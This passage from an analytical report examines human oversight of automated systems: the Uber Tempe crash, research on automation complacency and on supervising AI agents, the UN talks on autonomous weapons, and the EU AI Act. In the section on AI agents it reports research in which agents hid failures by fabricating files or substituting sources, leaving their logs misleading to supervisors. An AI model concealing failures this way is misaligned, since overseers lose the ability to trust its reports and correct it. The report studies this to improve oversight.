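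The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she kept the phone, and looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (inadequate monitoring of a system that usually works) as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

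Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had used two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to note unusual events on a laptop. After fitting a tablet that simplified the note-taking, the company gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB found that this increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed someone who might have noticed a hazard or reminded her of her duties. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the ban on phone use. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

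Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found on a closed course that the same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

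The causes again arose at several stages of the lifecycle. In planning, Uber had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, and it later halved the crew. In design, it left out mid-block crossings and the early alert. Yet its instructors used motorised dummies on a closed course to prepare operators for jaywalking pedestrians, so parts of the company knew about a hazard that the software could not represent. In operation, managers had recordings that could have revealed inattention but seldom watched them. The car was still under development, and Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure about misconfigured evaluations of its AI models also shows that harm can occur before deployment.

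The recordings show where the operator looked, but why she looked there can only be inferred. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but also described part of it as deliberate. She may simply have broken a rule. The 18 earlier violations do not show which explanation is right, because people also use phones in ordinary cars, but they did give Uber reason to expect such behaviour. Its safeguard depended on operators following a rule that the company knew some of them were breaking.

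### What research on monitoring adds

The Tempe operator and the Patriot crew needed different kinds of help. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the supervisor needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The Tempe operator had a brake pedal and a clear view, and investigators found no sign of fatigue or intoxication, but she was watching television and not trying to watch the road. A richer display would have done little to help her. The published findings on the Patriot crew point mainly to missing knowledge, which a camera aimed at the operator would not have supplied.

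Research on monitoring suggests that poor attention is a general problem. In its review, the NTSB cites evidence of complacency in simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. Horowitz and Kahn have since studied automation bias in national security across nine countries. According to the NTSB's review, people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails, and they are less complacent in simple tasks. This supports the possibility, raised earlier with invented numbers, that a better image-flagging tool makes the analyst less watchful. The review gives the direction of this effect but not its size.

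Results also depend on what researchers mean by effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards:

- Handover requires a person to take over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection requires the person to identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them.
- Synergy requires appropriate reliance, up to the point where person and machine together perform better than either would alone.

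The Tempe design required handover, while the analyst's job is mainly to detect errors. Gaube and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis of human–AI combinations by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in discussing synergy, and also as part of the evidence that supervisors can fail to detect errors or intervene effectively. Whether a combination appears to help depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an unaided analyst judges 70 per cent of images correctly, the tool 90 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. The pair would show a large gain over the analyst alone but a loss against the tool alone. Neither comparison would show whether the pair avoids the errors that matter most, such as confirming a flag on a civilian lorry.

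Faas and colleagues studied how experts do such work in four workshops, where small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked marks that an AI model had given to student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to look for marking errors in two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that relied on knowing the model's strengths and weaknesses or focused on borderline cases. The researchers analysed participants' comments and interface sketches, which cannot show whether any approach caught more errors. Checking only borderline cases would miss answers that the model had marked confidently but wrongly.

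Some of this evidence applies to trained professionals better than the rest. Complacency has appeared among trained professionals in aviation and air traffic control, so there is little reason to expect training to remove it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report by Georgetown University's CSET, concludes from an aviation case study that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. The Tempe operator had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor.

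The workshops, in contrast, used printed answers in short sessions and put no one in danger. They offer ideas for an analyst's interface, but little evidence of how she would perform after six hours, or how a missile crew would perform with seconds to decide. The accident reports cover real work under pressure, but investigators chose to study each failure because it was serious, so the reports cannot show how often crews with similar training and equipment caught an error in time.

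### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system, typically using a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps without separate instructions for each. Suppose the defence ministry replaces its image-flagging tool with an agent that also decides which images to request, searches old reports, sends a drone for a second look and writes a summary. The analyst, who used to compare each flag with its image, must now follow the agent's plan as it unfolds.

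Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising an agent is harder than checking a single recommendation, and that current products provide little support for it. A supervisor can check a recommendation before anyone acts on it, but an agent may already have deleted a file or made a payment by the time a person reads about it. The agent's record mixes plans, reasoning, tool calls and results, and it grows faster than most people can review it. The record can also mislead, because a model may invent a tool's output or give an explanation that does not match what produced its action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources for unavailable ones. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary would therefore be relying on the system she is supposed to check.

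The number of steps matters even if each one is easy to judge. Let e be the share of steps that are harmful, d the share of harmful steps that the supervisor catches, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that at least one harmful step gets through is

1 − (1 − e × (1 − d))ⁿ

With invented values of e = 0.01 and d = 0.80, the chance of an uncaught error is 0.2 per cent for one step but about 18 per cent for 100 steps. If the supervisor tires and d falls to 0.30, the chance for 100 steps rises to about 50 per cent. Real steps are not independent, because a wrong assumption early on may spoil everything after it, or a later check may reveal the mistake. The formula therefore shows only why whole tasks can fail often even when each approval is highly accurate.

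Mitchell and colleagues also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. The person approving each step also usually wants the task finished, which conflicts with their role as supervisor. Fewer prompts would reduce the fatigue, but each remaining approval would cover more actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest setting limits within which the agent may act freely and grouping related actions for the supervisor to judge together.

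They make the larger claim that supervising automation makes people worse at supervising it. People who use automation for long periods get less practice, so they lose some of the skill they need to recognise a failure. They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the system on them, a tired supervisor's approvals may lead it to produce confident, easily skimmed plans, which then receive even less scrutiny.

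The evidence for the claim is uneven. The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and it draws on decades of automation research, newer studies and self-reports. Its most direct evidence on agents comes from a study of experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, and the example does not show that the developers' skills had declined. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were using AI to do a task, not checking its work as a supervisor would, and reduced connectivity is at most indirect evidence that someone would miss an error.

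Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for users to adjust. The first reply is convincing about workload. Finding out whether supervision itself causes lasting decline would require a study that tracks the share of problems the same people detect over months, with a comparison group who continue to do the work by hand. Until someone conducts one, the practical case for protecting supervisors' attention is better supported than the claim that supervision does lasting damage to their skills.

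### Whether explanations, training and delays help

Designers often respond to poor supervision by adding an explanation, a training course or a pause. Each can make people more cautious without making their reliance better calibrated. Suppose the image-flagging tool raises 1,000 flags, of which 100 are wrong, and a forced pause increases the share of wrong flags the analyst catches from 60 to 80 per cent. She catches 20 more errors. If the pause also makes her reject 5 per cent of correct flags instead of 2 per cent, she discards 27 more real vehicles, so the pause would look better than it was in a study that reported only the errors she caught.

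Explanations have the weakest support as a remedy on their own. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools and transparency are necessary, but cite research in which explanations increased inappropriate trust. Users seldom examine each detail, and an explanation can be wrong or can focus them on the machine's answer before they have formed their own. Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues still asked for insight into the model's abilities and decisions, so people may want explanations that do not always help them. The analyst could find a wrong flag more persuasive if it came with a description of the features that made the object look like a truck. She would know which flags to doubt if she were warned that the tool often confuses lorries and army trucks at dusk.

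Training helps only if it teaches the right response. The Patriot operators' training encouraged trust in the software, so more of it might have made matters worse. Uber's operators learned about their system's limitations and practised emergencies, yet some still used their phones. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without the machine and teaching supervisors which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to notice when their own attention is flagging. These proposals address weaknesses that the accidents exposed, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how much they improve error detection. After the crash, Uber introduced new training, a second operator, a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away, and limits on driving time. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the camera began to address the gaps in oversight. It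 would be hard to isolate the effect of the training because Uber made these changes together.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a forced delay in which the person records a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, so that the recommendation does not anchor their first view. The analyst could mark any vehicles she sees before the tool's boxes appear. Unlike reviewing flagged images alone, this would give her a chance of finding vehicles that the tool had missed. She would not have time to do this at 400 flags an hour, so the ministry might reserve it for a sample of images or for flags that could contribute to a strike. Users may also resist such methods. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when those systems reduce over-reliance.

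A delay is useful only if the person knows that a decision is needed and has the information to make it. The one-second suppression in Tempe in theory gave the operator a chance to intervene, but the system did not alert her when the second began. A Patriot crew under missile attack could not safely wait for a longer discussion, so the time to deliberate was before the engagement, when planners could still narrow the classification criteria and agree on safe routes for returning aircraft.

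## What current rules require to be shown

Most current rules require organisations to show that human oversight is possible, but few require them to show how often it works. Some require a weapon's design to let a commander exercise judgement, for example, and others require a civil system to let someone stop it. The image-flagging tool could meet such a standard on its first day because the analyst has a reject button and a training certificate, but she might still catch only 30 per cent of the wrong flags.

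The rules also differ in which systems they cover. The UN texts and the US directive concern weapons, so they do not cover a tool that only sorts images for an analyst. British defence policy covers such tools, and the EU's AI Act would cover some civilian versions.

### How the UN talks came to name the interaction

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The parties assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS).

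The group's 2018 report presented the human role as a series of "touchpoints": political direction before development; research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, training, command and control; use and abort; and assessment after use. This widened a debate that had focused on the moment of attack, but the report set no standard for what people should do at each point.

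In 2019 the treaty's parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which covers human–machine interaction. Under this principle, the interaction should ensure that any use of a weapon complies with international law, and it may take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life cycle. Its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The principle does not set a minimum level of interaction, require any documentation or identify a responsible official, so a ministry could claim that almost any arrangement complies.

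Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group from 2024, proposed a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. He later told the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had spent 30 days of formal meetings on its mandate over three years. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was much more specific than the 2019 principle. It called on states to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures that included:

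- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself.

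The same draft listed what states should do before deployment and throughout the lifecycle. They should conduct legal reviews, run tests that include realistic simulations, train commanders and operators, provide understandable interfaces, and reduce automation bias as far as possible. It gave no figure for any of these, such as an acceptable rate of missed errors.

These requirements apply only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The image-flagging tool does not engage targets, so they do not apply to it. They would apply if the ministry linked the tool to a drone that attacked any object scoring above 0.9. The group's understanding, which In den Bosch recorded in a United Nations transcript, is that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a particular formation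 that military staff have identified themselves and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A drone sent against "any military vehicle in this valley" would be choosing from a class.

### What changed between the draft and the agreed elements

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026) lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which is the version to quote in a legal or procurement document. The UN's speech-recognition transcripts of the closing week are not official records, but they show what delegates changed and why. The chair and several delegations also described the outcome at the preparatory meeting a week later. The main differences from the December draft follow.

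| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States ensure that people understand its capabilities, limits and effects | People can understand its use and anticipated effects |
| Testing | Testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations | Technical characteristics of tests left to later work |
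| Training and interfaces | Training for commanders and operators; understandable interfaces | Not among the gaps that France listed |
| Changes by the weapon itself | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | A gap, according to France |
| Modified weapons | Review after significant changes | A gap, according to France and the United States |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that they cannot use lawfully | Chair removed the paragraph |

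The new word order in the phrase about the human role was deliberate. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel argued that "human judgment and control" suggested continuous human control over the weapon's operation, whereas people can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. The United Kingdom added that armed forces also need kinds of control other than human mechanisms. In its view, a person judges the expected effects of an attack, and measures of control then put that judgement into practice. Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one if the text kept the human role in deciding how much control is necessary. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended putting "human" before each noun.

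Taken alone, the new phrase allows for control that no person exercises. Greece accepted it because the accompanying text made clear that humans exercise the control, and Italy said that in the adopted version they do so directly or indirectly. Bangladesh had warned that the word "indirectly" should not reduce human involvement to something remote or procedural. Decisions made in planning and design may therefore count as evidence of control. A reviewer who accepts such evidence should examine it as closely as evidence about the operator.

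Ireland went further and proposed that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant control, which it considered impossible in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. In its view, the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The Patriot losses support the ICRC's approach, because planners had a better chance than the crews of limiting the weapon's effects.

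Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. The ICRC regarded them as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration and that some measures required only that a user *can* do something. Canada wanted states to choose among the measures according to context rather than treat them as cumulative obligations. After adoption, Panama regretted that the report lacked some of the operational guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

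The ICRC proposed that autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A farm building becomes a military objective only through its use or location, and it may have regained its protection by the time the weapon strikes. The limit would reduce mistaken strikes on objects like this, but it would not help refugees driving old army trucks, because a sensor would still detect a military vehicle.

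The change from ensuring that people understand a weapon to ensuring that they *can* understand it has the clearest consequences for evidence. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, In den Bosch explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. He was right that no manual can guarantee it, but a state can measure it. Suppose testers ask 20 commanders what the armed drone would do over farmland, and only 12 answer correctly. Under the December wording, the state would have reason to withhold the weapon until more commanders understood it. Under the September wording, it could reply that the answer is in the manual and that all 20 commanders had access to it.

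The wording on testing also became less specific. In the closing session, according to another United Nations transcript, one delegation asked the group to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations", because realistic simulations give users confidence in a system and inform their judgement. It also argued that a weapon need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform that judgement. France later listed the technical characteristics of tests and evaluations among the unfinished subjects. A state can therefore decide for itself whether a test in clear weather on a firing range is enough.

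In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer and left the matter to possible future negotiations. He explained to delegates that some could not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but continued to support a compromise.

### The 2026 Review Conference and the case for binding rules

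The Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that the group should recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, including whether it becomes a binding protocol to the convention. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". Anews also reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open. The conference created no new treaty duties and did not promise any.

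Supporters of a treaty argue mainly that it is urgent. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, cites growing reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The three organisations fear that these weapons will become entrenched in military practice before states agree on limits. Austria told the preparatory meeting that without common rules, states would interpret existing law in many different ways and so weaken it. It saw little use in another mandate for discussion alone, since ten years of discussion had not settled the remaining disputes.

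The ICRC wants binding rules that prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and that restrict the rest. It welcomed the draft elements as a record of areas where states had converged in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the last session. In den Bosch told ThePrint, an Indian news site, that some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps in a law that places duties on states and individuals but not on machines.

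Support for negotiations is broad, but the published figures measure different commitments. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the convention. The coalition later counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

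Opponents hold that existing law is sufficient. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. It also expects these weapons to reduce harm in war. India warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research and asked for rules that account for states' different security situations, but it did not reject an instrument. Yeni Şafak reports that the United States joined Russia in opposing a binding agreement at the conference.

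Türkiye put the narrowest reading of the agreed elements on record hours before their adoption. It stated that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. It reads "must" throughout the text, including in the paragraph on legal reviews, as reflecting only duties a state already has. This reading matters because Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the source of the explicit treaty duty to conduct such reviews. Türkiye added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

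The statement gives Türkiye's understanding and does not bind the other 127 parties. The ICRC also denies that control over a weapon's effects is a new rule, because it derives the requirement from existing law. Türkiye and the ICRC disagree about what existing law demands. The ICRC holds that it demands all the listed measures, while Türkiye accepts the text only as a "technical reference". A treaty could settle that disagreement, which is a better argument for one than the claim that no law governs autonomous weapons.

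The prospects for a treaty within the convention are poor. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) analysed the negotiations with a new dataset and found that several great powers consistently oppose new regulation, while weaker states form coalitions to increase their influence. Together, these patterns hinder the mutual concessions that consensus rules normally encourage. Supporters could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a decision, but the resulting treaty might not include some of the states most likely to use the weapons. South Africa and South Korea also warned against dividing the work among several forums.

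A treaty would determine who has to comply, but a duty to ensure that people "can" understand a weapon's effects would still be as vague and hard to audit as the present text. The United States proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons, and India suggested a forum on national implementation of the agreed elements. Such exchanges could produce usable test methods sooner than a treaty, although states with poor practices would have little reason to take part.

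### Defence policies on military AI

National policies and expert recommendations already cover more of the lifecycle than the UN elements do. *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has no legal force, but it covers military AI in general, including decision-support tools. It recommends that states build responsibility into a system from the design stage and keep people responsible throughout its lifecycle, and it links this to states' duty of due diligence. For the image-flagging tool, that duty would support a demand that the analysts' detection share be measured again after an update, but it would not specify what share is acceptable.

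The UK Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, is an internal rule. Its directive, published in November 2024, uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The policy applies to AI across defence, including both image-flagging tools and weapons. Each major part of the organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and project teams must assess and manage ethical risks throughout the lifecycle. More serious risks require approval at a higher level.

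JSP 936 also treats people and AI as a team whose members affect each other's performance. In the example, a project team under such a policy would have to explain what the analyst contributes, what she needs to understand and how the interface supports her. The senior officer could then reject a file that described only the software's accuracy. However, JSP 936 is an internal policy, and the ministry's own chain of command is mainly responsible for enforcing it. An outsider who suspects that a team completed its risk assessment mechanically has no direct way to challenge the assessment.

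The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 is older and narrower. The department issued it in 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. Weapon designs must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". CNAS (2023) notes in its annotated version that the 2023 update left this wording unchanged. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the image-flagging tool even if a commander used the confirmed flags to choose targets.

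For the weapons it covers, the directive requires more evidence than this general phrase suggests:

- Developers must verify and validate hardware and software, and testers must evaluate the weapon under realistic conditions.
- Trained operators must find the interface readily understandable, receive feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions.
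- Armed services must provide training, doctrine and procedures that match what the system can do.
- Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

Some supervised weapons do not need that senior approval, including those that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption exists because people cannot approve every shot in time. It also means that systems with a role similar to Patriot's do not get an extra review, although the evidence of failure in that role is unusually detailed.

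The meaning of "appropriate" remains open to dispute. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis from the US military academy at West Point, reads the standard as requiring commanders and operators to retain the ability to understand, intervene in and override a system. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the department to define appropriate human judgement in policy throughout the engagement process, rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activation. A test team following the Lieber Institute's reading would measure whether operators can stop the weapon in time. Under Deveraux's approach, it would also need to examine how well commanders judged the target area, the duration and the likely presence of civilians before activating the weapon.

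### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. But suppose the contractor adapts its tool to flag people in surveillance images for a civilian border agency. The Act lists detecting people in border control as a high-risk use. The contractor would be the "provider", who develops the system and puts it on the market, and the agency would be the "deployer", who uses it. Article 14, on human oversight, is addressed mainly to the provider.

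Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The word "effectively" could justify demanding performance data, since oversight that misses most errors is hardly effective. But the paragraph sets no minimum level of effectiveness and requires only that effective oversight be possible.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In the border example, such misuse includes an officer confirming flags without looking at them at the end of a long shift. A risk assessment that assumed perfect attention would therefore be incomplete.

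Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could build in a button for marking a flag as uncertain, while the agency would apply a limit of 60 flags an hour, since that depends on its staffing. This division is sensible, but a provider may be tempted to leave the difficult measures to the deployer.

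Paragraph 4 lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- **Understand and monitor.** They can understand the system's capacities and limits and notice anomalies. The officer might need to know that the tool performs badly in fog.
- **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act mentions systems that give recommendations in particular.
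- **Interpret the output.** They can tell what a score of 0.7 means and what it does not mean.
- **Disregard or reverse it.** They can decide not to use the system in a given situation, or override its output.
- **Intervene or stop.** They can interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The clause on automation bias matches the research least well. A warning on the screen could make the officer aware of the bias without improving her detection share, just as some of Uber's operators knew the rule about phones and still broke it. A product can also comply with the clause on overriding while oversight remains poor, for example if the officer has a working reject button but her supervisor criticises every rejection.

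Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, which makes the second person less likely to repeat the first one's mistake. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. A false match in these areas can have severe consequences for the person concerned.

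Article 26 specifies some of what Article 14 leaves to the deployer. The border agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The provider must include an assessment of the oversight measures in the technical documentation. An inspector could compare the agency's records with this documentation to check whether the agency's workload matches the conditions the provider assumed.

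These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses the Act lists directly, such as border control, and the later one covers AI in products that other EU safety legislation already regulates. Once the duties apply, providers or deployers that breach them can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

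Technical standards are supposed to turn the article's general phrases into specifications. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's *Official Journal*, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing these standards at the Commission's request, and one draft covers human oversight, logging and transparency. They missed their 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

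Providers can use the extra time to collect evidence that a standard might not require. For the border tool, the most useful evidence would be trained officers' detection share at a realistic workload and the share of correct flags they reject. Both figures would help show whether oversight is effective under paragraph 1, whichever interface the final standard describes.

### Legal force and evidence compared

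| Rule | Legal force | Whom it binds | Stage | Evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principle on human–machine interaction (2019) | Political commitment | No one legally; addressed to states | Whole lifecycle | None specified |
| CCW elements (September 2026) | Consensus text without treaty force; existing law still applies | No one beyond existing duties; addressed to states | Development to use | Legal review; information that lets people understand the weapon's effects |
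| *Responsible by Design* (2025) | Recommendations | No one; addressed mainly to states | Whole lifecycle | Thorough testing that adapts as risks change |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Internal policy | UK Ministry of Defence staff | Whole lifecycle | Ethical risk assessment, records and approval at the right level |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Internal policy | US defence department | Design to fielding | Realistic tests, an understandable interface, training and, for some weapons, senior approval |
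| AI Act, Article 14 | EU law, applicable from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design and development | Documentation that people can understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | EU law, with the same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | Operation | Competent overseers with authority, monitoring and logs |

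## Planning and design: dividing the work between people and machine

According to Dorsey and colleagues, before anyone writes code, an organisation sets the system's objectives, decides how much risk is acceptable, identifies the intended uses and divides responsibilities between people and machines. For the image-flagging tool, these decisions largely determine how many flags the analyst receives, what she sees beside each one, and what happens when she objects.

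### Whether to build the system

The AutoPractices Project advises planners to identify uses for which AI is unsuitable and to consider whether routine use would erode people's skills. An analyst who only checks the tool's flags may lose the ability to search an unmarked image, which she will need when the tool fails. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) includes a worked example on facial recognition for targeting. It asks why anyone should design this system, whether forces need to target individuals at all rather than facilities, and whether the system would distinguish targets better and so reduce harm to civilians.

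Planners can answer such questions only by comparing the system with an alternative. Suppose the drones and satellites deliver 10,000 images a day, and ten analysts can examine 2,000 of them. If the commander needs only the 3,000 images that show convoy routes, five more analysts could do the work without the system. If he needs all 10,000, the ministry would have to hire 40 more, and the case for the system is much stronger.

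*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision Making* (2021), by the US research organisation CNA, identifies 13 categories of risk to consider before transferring a decision to a machine. CNA derived them from 565 "risk elements" in hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomy in weapons. That range of sources makes it harder for planners to overlook a risk they would rather not discuss, but they still have to decide how much each risk matters.

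The planning file should record which alternatives the ministry considered, why it preferred the tool, and what finding would reverse the decision. The ministry should also revisit the decision during procurement because, as Conn and colleagues point out, the requirements agreed in contract negotiations may differ from those in the original design.

### Intended use, functions and authority

A statement of intended use should be precise enough for someone to notice a breach. The AutoPractices Project suggests limits on area, time and type of target. For the tool, the ministry might write: "Between sunrise and sunset, over desert and open farmland, the tool may flag vehicles for an analyst to examine. No one may select a target on the basis of a flag alone." A supervisor can check the time and the terrain, and an auditor can check whether a target file contains evidence other than the flag.

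Conn and colleagues propose keeping such statements in a register with an entry for each autonomous capability, because a single system may contain many. Each entry would list the capability's intended uses, programming techniques, known risks, and internal and external components, along with what people should watch for in design, procurement, testing, training and deployment. A public international database would hold general information about each capability, while the developer would keep a more detailed and probably confidential register for its own system. The register would also cover decision-support systems, which may contribute to civilian deaths without counting as autonomous weapons. The scheme remains a proposal, and its value would depend on someone updating each entry when the capability's use changes.

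The next step is function allocation, which means deciding whether a person, the machine or both should perform each task. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024) divides work by general strengths. It assigns analytical work on complex problems to AI and handling uncertainty to people, who can draw on creativity, intuition and experience. This is a reasonable first draft, but it has the weakness Bode identified, that handing over one task changes the tasks that remain. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, expects the balance to vary with the mission, the pace of battle, the domain and the maturity of the technology. This suggests allocating each function for a stated context and reviewing the allocation when that context changes.

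| Function | Machine's part | Person's part | Who may refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the search area | None | Commander chooses within the stated limits | Legal adviser can object before the mission |
| Find vehicles | Scores objects and flags those above a threshold | Analyst searches a daily sample of unflagged images | Analyst can exclude an area where the tool performs badly |
| Order the queue | Puts flags near troops first | Shift supervisor sets the rule | Supervisor can hold the queue |
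| Judge a flag | Shows the score and surrounding terrain | Analyst confirms, rejects or marks it uncertain | Analyst |
| Check before a strike | Retrieves other reports from the same place | Second officer judges the evidence without seeing the analyst's verdict | Second officer |
| Order a strike | None | Commander decides | Commander |

Reviewing the daily sample of unflagged images gives the analyst practice in searching and reveals some of the vehicles the tool missed. The review takes time, so the staffing plan has to include it.

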